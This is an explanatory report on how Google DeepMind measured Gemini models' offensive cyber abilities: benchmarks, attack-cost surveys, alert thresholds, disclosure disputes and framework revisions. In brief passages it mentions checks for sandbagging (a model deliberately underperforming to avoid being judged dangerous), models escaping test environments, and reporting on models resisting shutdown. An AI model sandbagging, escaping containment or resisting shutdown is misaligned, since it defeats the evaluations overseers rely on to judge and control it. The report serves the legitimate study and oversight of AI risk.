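By 2025, Google could also learn little from the suite about how its models were improving. The easy and medium challenges had become too easy, while those from Hack The Box were still too hard. If a model already solves 74 of 76 challenges, a much better model can solve only two more. By November 2025, Google had retired the suite because it added little to the results of the key skills benchmark.

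### Finding the expensive parts of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues designed the method behind the key skills benchmark. They started with records of real attacks, including more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across over 20 countries. From these they chose seven types of attack:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving up information or opening something harmful
- malware, such as ransomware
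- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which targets the database behind a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that nobody has yet had a chance to repair

The researchers favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and would benefit from AI. Judging whether an attack would benefit from AI requires a forecast, because records of AI misuse show what people tried with the models they had and may omit attacks that only a much stronger model would make practical. The researchers partly made up for this by also studying databases of major incidents, whether or not the attackers had used AI.

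They then split attacks into seven phases, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and looked for the phases that required the most resources. They used attack records from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and surveyed ten Google experts in offensive security. The survey covered 13 major attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid.

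Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and expenses needed to repeat each phase. They had to assume that a Google security expert of median skill was doing the work without AI tools. They gave their estimates as ranges and rated their confidence. Seven of the attacks had two estimators and six had one, so a second expert commented on each of those six.

The researchers costed working time using a salary of $500,000, then calculated each phase's share of the total cost. They called a phase a bottleneck if its share was at least 10 per cent.

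| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation (preparing malicious code) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery (getting the code to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing the captured machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
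| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |

If a model eliminated the cost of weaponisation and changed nothing else, the total cost of an attack with these average shares would fall by a factor of about 1.6. To reach the tenfold cut in the uplift definition, the model would have to eliminate the cost of every phase except installation and command-and-control.

But the survey covers so few attacks that one unusual case can shift the averages and change which skills look most important. When the researchers left out the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used software, the average share for actions on objectives fell from 17.6 to 11 per cent, and the phase's average cost fell from $525,000 to $16,500.

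The survey may also have missed some of the original attackers' costs. The experts received detailed descriptions of what the attackers did in each phase, but the attackers had to work out those steps themselves and presumably spent time on ideas that failed. A model that helps someone choose a good plan could save money that the estimates don't include.

The assumed salary also matters, because a criminal group might pay its hackers a tenth as much as Google does. If labour were the only cost in every phase, lower pay would not change each phase's share of the total cost. But if one phase also needed expensive equipment, lower pay would make that phase a larger share of the total, and a model that replaced only labour would save a smaller share.

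### The key skills benchmark

To test models on these bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber tests for AI. Keeping the challenges private reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. Some challenges require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. Others test whether it can avoid detection or pursue a broader goal across a simulated network.

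Experts graded each challenge separately for difficulty, using their own judgment and comparisons with public tasks. Two "strawman" challenges test only whether the model can follow basic instructions. The eight easy ones involve common flaws in a new setting, and the 28 medium ones take several steps. The 12 hard ones require several insights and substantial technical work, and would be difficult even for experienced practitioners.

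The team first reported on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50: both strawman challenges, four easy, four medium and one hard. Many of its failures came from simple mistakes, such as using the wrong option in a command or inventing one. It also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of an approach that wasn't working. The researchers concluded that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

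| Skill | Success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

The two lowest rates are consistent with one solved challenge out of nine and one out of sixteen. If those are the actual counts, one more success would have doubled either rate, so small differences between skills mean very little.

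The model did best at staying hidden, possibly because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) noted in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that existing tests often overlooked this part of an attack, even though AI could be particularly effective there. However, Rodriguez and colleagues linked the skill mainly to installation and to command and control, the two lowest-cost phases in their survey. By their figures, even perfect help with both would cut the cost of an average attack by only about a tenth. Staying hidden may still matter a great deal, because an attack that defenders detect early can fail completely. A measure based on the cost of repeating a successful attack doesn't capture that benefit well.

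For Gemini 2.5, Google used 48 challenges, as many as the original set had without its two strawman challenges. It sorted them into reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Google treats the benchmark as a proxy for uplift because even partly automating these skills could reduce the resources attackers need.

Pattern Labs also tests models for other developers. In Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), the two companies describe tests ranging from single challenges to simulations of complex networks. Sharing a supplier could make developers' models easier to compare if the models were given the same challenges under the same conditions, but it could also leave several developers with the same blind spots.

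### From solved challenges to the cost of an attack

The uplift level concerns the cost of an attack, but the benchmark only counts captured flags. To connect the two, Rodriguez and colleagues planned to measure how quickly and reliably a model did a task, how much expertise its user still needed, and whether it could repeat the task against many targets. They would then combine these measurements into a "cost differential score". Their published results contain success rates and a chart of where AI might reduce costs, but no final score.

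Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a process that relies more on expert estimates. Staff went through more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, each with one or two specialists, to estimate what every phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates informed how they interpreted the test results, but cybersecurity experts still decided whether the model had reached the critical level.

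Suppose weaponisation makes up 36 per cent of an attack's cost, and a model solves a hard challenge that involves writing an exploit. If the experts think this skill would halve the cost of weaponisation, the whole attack becomes 18 per cent cheaper. If they think it would save nine-tenths, the attack becomes 32 per cent cheaper. The same test result could lead to either estimate, depending on how closely the experts think the challenge resembles real exploit work and how much time they think a person would still spend directing the model.

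For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the experts also examined records of individual attempts, because they can learn more from how the model solved a challenge than from the score alone. The records could show, for example, whether a model failed immediately or came within one command of the flag. A near miss matters more for uplift because a human partner could supply the missing command.

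A general weakness of using the benchmark to measure uplift is that it tests the model alone, whereas uplift concerns a person and a model working together. A skilled attacker could spend a few seconds correcting many of the errors that stopped Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the model might be more useful than its score suggests. It might also be less useful, because solving a challenge saves little time if the attacker could have solved it in ten minutes.

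A more direct test would be to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare how long each group takes. Rodriguez and colleagues mention such uplift studies among the existing methods. But studying uplift for professional attackers would require many highly paid specialists to work on tasks that might take weeks. Capture-the-flag challenges are much cheaper to run and repeat, so they are a sensible choice for regular testing, but interpreting the results takes more expert judgment.

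Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro don't give the score that triggers the cyber alert either. *Gemini 2.5* describes the alert thresholds as internal. It defines the threshold for machine learning research as a specific average score across all the challenges, but gives no equivalent rule for cyber. Outsiders can see how many challenges a model solved and whether Google declared an alert, but they can't check that Google's decision follows from the results.

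### Tools and repeated attempts

A model's score also depends on how testers set it up. For Gemini 2.5, Google used a simple program that prompted the model to plan and to adjust its plan as it went, and let it run commands and Python scripts. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google added a web search tool and a tool for reading long files, and allowed more steps per attempt. The program also gave the model up to five chances to correct a badly formed command before that step failed.

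The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model's performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. An attacker who spends months building better software around a model could therefore get better results from it than Google did in its tests. The safety buffer should leave some room for this, but it's hard to know how much is enough.

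The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a model with a 2 per cent chance per attempt, the results look like this:

| Attempts at each challenge | Chance of solving it at least once | Expected solves out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
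| 10 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 7.6 |
| 100 | 87% | 10.4 |

The same model could look weak or very strong on the 12 hard challenges, depending only on how many attempts it got. According to its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google gave the larger Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts per challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 3 Pro 75. Google acknowledges that these differences, along with the new tools and longer step limits, prevent a strict comparison across models. It chose to measure the newest models as accurately as possible because older ones are further from the critical levels.

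Giving a model enough attempts is the right priority for an early warning, because too few could hide a dangerous ability. But this priority also means a rise in the score from one model to the next isn't a clean measure of progress.

Whether many attempts are realistic depends on the task. An attacker writing an exploit can test it a hundred times on a private copy of the software, and the failures use only computing time. Someone already inside a company's network may get just one chance before an alarm goes off. Counting one success in a hundred attempts as a pass is therefore fair for writing exploits, but it greatly overstates a model's ability to carry out an intrusion.

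Google updated a few of the challenges for the tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to make them more realistic. This also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models, so scores from before and after the update aren't quite comparable.

Google also checks samples of the models' attempts for faults in the test environment, and staff use Gemini to help sort through the records. For Gemini 3 Pro, the automated checks covered hallucinations, failed tool calls and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to avoid being identified as dangerous. Google found no examples of sandbagging. Reviewers must decide what to do when a model finds the flag in a way the designers didn't intend, which may show ingenuity or just a badly built challenge.

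### From single challenges to defended networks

Most of the original 50 challenges test one bottleneck at a time, whereas an early mistake in a real attack can cause later steps to fail. If a model had a 70 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, and any failure ended the attack, it would complete all four 24 per cent of the time.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, who built their own benchmark of realistic challenges, write that AI agents' capabilities in realistic offensive settings are "poorly understood". CSIS says that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce sensitive systems such as classified networks, and shouldn't try to, given that models have recently escaped from test environments.

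Outside testers tested Gemini 2.5 in partly realistic conditions. They set up virtual company networks with realistic flaws, simulated the behaviour of employees, and tried to include obstacles such as misleading data and active defences. They found Gemini 2.5 Pro much more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google published no scores from these tests, so readers can't tell how much difference the defences made.

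In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) also reported results for its 3.5 Flash Cyber model on CyberGym, a benchmark built from hundreds of vulnerabilities in real software. Using real vulnerabilities avoids the problem of artificial flaws, but finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Google presented the results as evidence of how well the model worked as a security product and didn't connect them to the alert threshold.

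Google expected the original benchmark to become too easy for models, so it worked with the same outside company on a harder set of 13 challenges for the framework's own tests. Each challenge simulates a complete attack with several stages. A model might have to study the target, exploit one flaw, explore the network behind it and then exploit another. The set covers all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues identified. In preliminary results from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges.

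Complete attacks test autonomy better than isolated challenges do, but they can understate uplift. Suppose a model finishes every stage except one, which a human expert could complete in an afternoon. The model would score zero, even though it and the expert together might carry out the attack at a fraction of its usual cost. Google said it hoped to publish more details of the new benchmark. The number of stages a model completes before it gets stuck would be especially useful, because it would distinguish a model that fails at the first stage from one that needs an afternoon of expert help.

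## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think reach the cyber alert threshold

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025, was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold. The alert was for cyber uplift level 1, which a model reaches if it can cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Google concluded that the model had reached neither that level nor cyber autonomy level 1, and in August it concluded the same about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google published both models' test scores but not the score that triggers the alert, and it said very little about what it did in response.

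### How the alert became public

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. Google published one three weeks later and soon revised it.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an "experimental" release with no model card |
| 16 April | First model card, with no results from the framework's tests |
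| 28 April | Updated card of 17 pages, with details of specific tests |
| 6 May | A newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with stronger coding skills |
| 9 May | Card updated again to cover the newer version |
| 17 June | Technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, with new cyber scores |
| 1 August | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

The 16 April edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists the framework's evaluations among the types of tests, but it contains no cyber scores or mention of an alert. Google promised a series of separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

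According to TIME, the 28 April update was the first to give details of specific evaluations. In it, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. TIME doesn't mention the alert, but the 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) does. Google very probably disclosed the alert on 28 April, because the May edition reports it in a passage about the March version of the model. Google put its findings on the newer version in separate paragraphs labelled as updates, which don't include the alert. The technical report repeated the disclosure seven weeks later.

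If that is right, people had been using the model for 34 days before they could learn that it had reached the alert threshold. It's less clear when Google knew. In the April card, Google listed the framework's evaluations among the tests done before release. In May, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. Google gave no dates for the cyber tests in either edition.

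Google may have finished the tests before 25 March, in which case it released the model knowing about the alert and published nothing about it for a month. Or it may have finished them later and relied on the older model's results in the meantime. The safety buffer is partly meant to allow such reliance, because if Gemini 2.0 was below the alert threshold, its successor should still be below the critical level. Either course would have complied with version 2.0 of the framework, which doesn't require Google to announce an alert or delay a release because of one.

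### The criticism and Google's reply

Two weeks after the release, Nolan and Kahn (2025) argued in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken several public promises. Google had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including the results of dangerous-capability tests where it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, told them that companies unable to keep such basic commitments were releasing models too quickly.

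Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". TIME reports that on 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, described the release as an experiment to gather feedback and said that Google would publish a model card at the production launch. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

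The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the delay, because an attacker can use an experimental model just as well as a finished one. Version 2.0 of the framework has a similar gap, because its release rule doesn't cover trial versions. A company could therefore give a model at a critical level to a very large number of people before anyone had to accept a safety case.

The first model card didn't satisfy critics either. The day after it appeared, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome".

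On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The activist group PauseAI published their open letter, whose signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories asked Google to set a timetable for publishing future safety reports and to adopt a more common-sense definition of deployment.

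Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But it acknowledged giving the institute access only after the March release, so the institute's tests can't have informed the decision to release. Google DeepMind also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its outside testers.

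Whether Google broke its promises depends partly on how strictly one reads them. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline, so Google could argue that a report five weeks after release still fulfilled them. The Seoul commitments also let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. But that exception can't explain the delay, because Google later published the results.

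The critics have a better case if the commitments are judged by their purpose. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and security teams might want to know quickly that a widely available model has become much better at hacking. The delay probably did little harm, because Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below the critical level. A similar delay would matter much more for a model near or past that level.

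Once Google published its cyber results, its reporting compared well with that of other developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the reporting of seven companies. It rated the cyber sections from Google DeepMind and Anthropic as highly detailed and OpenAI's as moderately detailed. It found minimal information from Meta and none from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu.

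### The scores and the two verdicts

Google published three sets of cyber scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering the March version, the May version, and versions up to 5 June. The table also gives the scores of Deep Think, which Google tested later.

| Test and difficulty | March version | May version | Up to 5 June | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence suite, easy | 75/76 | not given | 74/76 | 73/76 |
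| Autonomous offence suite, medium | 10/13 | not given | 11/13 | 13/13 |
| Autonomous offence suite, hard | 1/13 | not given | 1/13 | 3/13 |
| Key skills benchmark, easy | 6/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| Key skills benchmark, medium | 11/28 | 13/28 | 14/28 | 17/28 |
| Key skills benchmark, hard | 4/12 | 4/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86 of 102 challenges on the autonomous offence suite in both March and June. The total on the key skills benchmark rose from 21 of 48 in March to 22 in May and 27 in June.

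Google's May update was meant to make the model better at programming. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, promised "even stronger coding capabilities", and the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 70.4 to 75.6 per cent. But it solved only one more cyber challenge. Better programming may not make a model much better at hacking, although a difference of one challenge is far too small to show whether this is true.

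In June, *Gemini 2.5* described the model's results on the hard challenges as showing "surprisingly high aptitude". The model had now solved six of the twelve, up from four. Some of the increase may come from extra attempts. For a later comparison, Google DeepMind grouped two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave each 50 attempts per challenge. If it had already grouped versions in June, a challenge would have counted as solved when either version succeeded once.

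Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached the autonomy level, but it changed its reason. In May, it cited the model's trouble with the hardest challenges, which it considered representative of real-world difficulty. This argument is strange because the level concerns organisations with weak security, and an attacker often needs only a known flaw to break into one. The model had solved 10 of the 13 medium challenges in the suite.

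The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, gives a better reason for the verdict, which is that the model could not "consistently complete" about half of the medium and hard challenges. Consistency matters for automation because a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts needs somebody to supervise it or a target that tolerates many failures. But Google published only the number of challenges the model solved at least once, not its success rate per attempt, which would have shown how consistently it solved them.

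For the uplift level, Google found that the model had improved at several phases of an attack but was "still limited". In May, Google wrote that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges. In June, after the score had risen to six of twelve, it changed "most" to "many". The model performed well enough to pass the alert threshold, which Google said meant that revisions "in the next few months" might lead to a model at the critical level.

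Elsewhere in the same documents, Google expected that models might reach the level "in the foreseeable future", which could be much longer. It gave no estimate of how far Gemini 2.5 Pro had reduced the cost of an attack. A threefold and an eightfold reduction would both be below the tenfold level, but only the eightfold one would be close to it. Readers could have judged the remaining distance better from even a rough range than from the count of solved challenges.

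According to the Google card of 9 May, staff and AI tools also made basic checks of the tests for errors and obvious cheating, and found nothing that would invalidate the results. When Google described which attempts at the cyber tests it had examined, it named only the three sets in the autonomous offence suite and not the key skills benchmark, although the uplift verdict depended much more heavily on the latter.

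### What Google did after the alert

Google announced a response plan, under which it would test its models' cyber capabilities more often and speed up its work on mitigations. It didn't publish the plan.

Google has published some evidence of the extra testing. It repeated part of its cyber evaluation on the May version and published the results three days after releasing that version. It reported new scores in June, and *Gemini 2.5* states that no model reached the critical level in the additional tests. However, Google did not publish its old or new testing schedule, so outsiders cannot tell how much more often it was testing.

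Google also gave outside groups several weeks with the May version, and they could adjust its safety filters just as ordinary users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, could. *Gemini 2.5* distinguishes two kinds of help that these groups looked for. "Capability uplift" makes an attacker more skilled, for example at discovering vulnerabilities or planning an attack. "Throughput uplift" speeds up repetitive work, so the same attacker can handle more targets. Capture-the-flag scores provide little evidence about throughput, because each challenge has only one target.

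These tests were only partly independent. The outside groups chose their own methods and wrote their own reports, but Google's experts rated the severity of the findings and noted whether any of them crossed a critical level. The groups also didn't test the version that went on general release. They compared the version they did test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their findings don't show how much had changed since Gemini 2.0.

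Google disclosed even less about the mitigations. In May it reported that it had accelerated work on them, and by August it had "deployed mitigations" for cyber, without naming any. All the cards contain the same general list of safeguards, including filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model and adding safety filters to products. This list can't describe the response to the alert, because Google published it on 16 April, before it disclosed the alert or announced a response plan.

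Google could have said whether it had trained the model to refuse certain kinds of request, or whether it monitored accounts for signs of attacks, without giving attackers much help. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the alert led to stronger protection or only to more tests. Google had good reasons to keep some other details private. Attackers could use an exact description of a filter to get around it, and Google may still have been deciding which requests to block, since many of them are useful to defenders too.

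### Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that considers several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. SecurityBrief reported that when Google introduced Deep Think, the company was taking extra time for more frontier safety evaluations before a wider release. Google then ran its full set of tests because it considered Deep Think exceptionally different from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested.

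Deep Think solved 89 of the 102 challenges in the autonomous offence suite, three more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was the first Gemini model to solve all 13 challenges in Google's in-house set. It also solved three of the 13 hard challenges from Hack The Box, compared with one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Deep Think solved 27 of the 48 challenges in the key skills benchmark, the same total as Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. It did better on the medium challenges and worse on the hard ones. Google had made a few of the challenges harder in the meantime, so the lower score on the hard ones may not mean that Deep Think was weaker at the most difficult work. Google DeepMind found that Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the updated benchmark, even though Deep Think had only 50 attempts at each hard challenge and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 between them.

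Google concluded that Deep Think still met the alert threshold for the uplift level and had reached neither cyber level. As before, it based this on the model's difficulty with the harder challenges. In the outside groups' interim results, Deep Think's cyber capabilities were similar to those of earlier models. Google published these results with the model card while the groups were still testing.

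Google had tested a preliminary version of Deep Think, with a slightly different prompt and without some later changes for handling long answers. Google didn't think these differences affected its conclusions. They were probably minor, but the changes for long answers could matter for hard cyber challenges, which may require a model to keep track of many steps.

By August the alert provided little new information. An alert threshold is useful the first time a model crosses it, because it separates that model from its weaker predecessors. After that, a model slightly stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro and one just short of the critical level trigger the same alert. Readers who wanted to know whether Deep Think was closer to the critical level than Gemini 2.5 Pro had to look at the scores.

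### How little the scores settle

The scores are hard to interpret because the hardest sets contain only 12 or 13 challenges. If these challenges are a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, the score on each set is an estimate of the share of that collection the model could solve under the same conditions.

Statisticians often answer this with a Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* challenges, the limits of the interval are:

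(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95 per cent interval, *z* is 1.96. Deep Think solved 3 of the 13 Hack The Box challenges, so *p* is about 0.23 and *n* is 13. The formula gives a midpoint of 0.29 and a margin of 0.21 on each side, so Deep Think might solve anywhere from about 8 to 50 per cent of challenges of this kind.

| Set | Model | Solved | 95% range for the true rate |
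|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous suite, hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 1/13 | 1% to 33% |
| Autonomous suite, hard | Deep Think | 3/13 | 8% to 50% |
| Key skills, hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 6/12 | 25% to 75% |
| Key skills, hard | Deep Think | 4/12 | 14% to 61% |
| Key skills, medium | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 14/28 | 33% to 67% |
| Key skills, medium | Deep Think | 17/28 | 42% to 76% |

The ranges for the two models overlap heavily in every set. On the Hack The Box challenges, Deep Think solved only three and Gemini 2.5 Pro only one. If both models were equally capable and each had faced its own random sample of 13 challenges, four successes would split at least this unevenly about 59 per cent of the time.

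Both models faced the same challenges, which makes the comparison somewhat more informative. But even if Deep Think solved the one challenge that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved and two others, those two might not reflect a real difference in ability, because a model given a few dozen attempts at most can miss a challenge that it is capable of solving.

Google would need many more hard challenges to estimate the success rate precisely. If the true rate is about 23 per cent, it would take nearly 70 to narrow the margin of error to 10 percentage points on each side. Producing that many would take a lot of work, since each has to be difficult for an experienced professional. A larger set would also reduce only the error due to chance. Experts chose the challenges deliberately rather than at random, so the set could still differ from real attacks in ways that a confidence interval doesn't measure.

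Google's experts also had records of the individual attempts, but Google published no analysis of those records for either model. The published scores are consistent with either very limited skills or the ability to do a good deal of professional work, so readers have to trust the experts' judgment about which it is.

### A fuller response to biological and chemical risk

In the same card, Google DeepMind described its response to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in much more detail. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold there too, and Google couldn't yet determine whether the model had reached the critical level, which concerns helping people cause mass casualties.

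Google had asked 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, to examine specific scenarios in depth. They estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model's help and how much time the attacker would save. They found substantial uplift in some parts of the process compared with searching the web. Such estimates are much closer to what an uplift level is meant to measure than a score on a set of challenges is. Google reported no similar survey for cyber, although security experts could have estimated how much time Deep Think would save in each phase of an attack.

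Because it couldn't rule out the critical level, Google took a precautionary approach and released Deep Think with extra safeguards:

- measures in the model and the surrounding system to stop it from giving dangerous help, along with limits on use
- automated monitoring that flags possible misuse for human reviewers, including specialists
- action against abusive accounts, including disabling them
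- continual attempts by red teams to get past the safeguards

Google also wrote an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Google didn't publish the safety case, so outsiders couldn't test the argument, but they knew what kinds of protection existed and who had reviewed them.

The different treatment is largely consistent with version 2.0 of the framework, which requires a safety case only for a model at a critical level. Google had concluded that Deep Think was below both cyber levels, but its finding on weapons of mass destruction was unresolved. A mistake about those weapons could also do far more harm. Google argued that building one takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives monitors more chances to notice. Someone who needs help with a single exploit may need only one conversation.

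Still, the firm "no" on cyber is hard to reconcile with the evidence Google published. Its tests were consistent with a wide range of ability, and it had warned in the spring that a model might reach the uplift level within a few months. Google may have had stronger evidence from the attempts its experts read. If so, it could have explained why that evidence ruled out a tenfold reduction in cost when a larger expert study hadn't settled the question for weapons.

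The difference in disclosure is harder to justify than the difference in safeguards. Google kept its weapons scenarios secret to prevent misuse but still described the types of protection it used. It could also have described the types of cyber mitigations it had already deployed.

Google stated that its security for the model's weights already matched RAND's level 2, which version 2.0 recommended for the weapons threshold and both cyber levels. By Google's account, then, Deep Think already had the recommended protection against theft even if it had reached a cyber level. The missing information is about misuse by people with ordinary access to the model.

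### The unpublished trigger

Outsiders can only estimate a range for the cyber trigger from which models set off the alert and which didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to set it off, and its March version solved 21 of 48 key skills challenges. The experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved nine of the original 48, excluding two simple checks of whether it could follow instructions. If the trigger is a total score, it could be anywhere from 10 to 21.

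The trigger might instead depend on the hard challenges, where the score rose from one to four, or on a particular skill. Google's experts might also judge each case without a fixed score. The alert on weapons suggests this is possible, since it came mainly from the experts' findings and the model's general capabilities. Even the rough range is uncertain because the number of attempts differed.

*Gemini 2.5* gives somewhat more detail about how Google chose the alert threshold for AI research. Google set the required average score above human performance because the test consists of short tasks that need little background knowledge, and it expected AI systems to master such tasks early. The exact number is still secret, but readers can evaluate this reasoning, whereas they have no equivalent explanation for the cyber threshold.

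The strongest reason to publish the trigger is that a company under commercial pressure could otherwise choose it after seeing the results. If Google had wanted to avoid an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could have decided that 21 of 48 wasn't enough, and nobody outside the company would have known. Google did declare the alert, which counts in its favour, but the alert required only a plan and more tests. A company would be more tempted to avoid an alert that could delay an important product.

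Publishing the threshold would also let people detect errors and changes. Between two editions of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google recalculated the model's result on AI research tasks using METR's method and disclosed the correction. Readers need to know the threshold to tell whether a correction like this moves a model across it and so changes the verdict.

Publishing the alert threshold would also help people judge how much warning an alert provides. In 2025 Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels. In the May card it wrote that if a model didn't reach the alert threshold, it could "assume" that no model developed before the next round of tests would reach the critical level. In June it softened this, calling that outcome "unlikely". Outsiders can't check either claim without knowing where the alert threshold is.

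There are reasonable arguments against publishing a number. The test changes often. Google made some challenges harder within weeks of the June report, so a score of 20 on the old version could reflect a quite different level of capability from a 20 on the new one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies can find it challenging to set and evaluate cyber thresholds. A public number could make the process look more exact than it is, especially when one extra success in 50 attempts could push a model over the threshold.

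A public threshold could also encourage a company to manage its scores. If everyone knew that 20 solved challenges triggered an alert, managers might stop after 30 attempts when the model had solved 19. A secret threshold creates the same temptation, but it would be stronger if customers and journalists were watching for the model to reach 20. Requiring the company to set the number of attempts in advance and publish it would remove much of this risk.

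The danger of helping attackers is a much weaker objection. The challenges are private, and a criminal who learned that the alert required 20 successes would gain nothing useful for an attack. The weapons scenarios are different because they could point an attacker towards the most important steps.

Google could answer most of the practical objections by publishing the trigger, the test version and the number of attempts with each set of results. It could change the trigger when it changed the test, as long as it explained why. If the decision depends on expert judgment, Google could publish the experts' criteria and main reasons. If it considered even that too sensitive, it could give the trigger to an outside body such as the AI Security Institute before testing began, and that body could confirm afterwards whether Google had followed its own rule.

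## The revisions of September 2025 and April 2026: one cyber level and a movable alert

On 22 September 2025, seven weeks after publishing its assessment of Deep Think, Google DeepMind replaced the rules it had used for that assessment. Version 3.0 of the framework has one cyber level instead of two and defines it by harm rather than cost. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps that definition but lets Google move the alert threshold after a model reaches it.

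| Clause | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber levels | Autonomy 1 and uplift 1 | Uplift 1 | Uplift 1 |
| Test for uplift | Attack costs fall to a tenth or less | Additional expected harm at severe scale | As in 3.0 |
| Baseline | AI tools of 2024 | No generative AI | As in 3.0 |
| Basis for a cyber alert | A threshold in the tests | A threshold in the tests | Test results, expert assessments and other information |
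| Plan if the model is far from the level | May add more assessments | May add more assessments | May update the alert threshold |
| Plan if safeguards fall short | May pause release or development | No such passage | No such passage |
| Releases that need a safety case at the critical level | General availability | Any release outside Google | Any release outside Google |
| Recommended security | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |

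The cyber changes attracted little notice. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) focused on that risk and on a new category for manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 for Google DeepMind in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and didn't mention the cyber levels.

### Expected harm instead of cost

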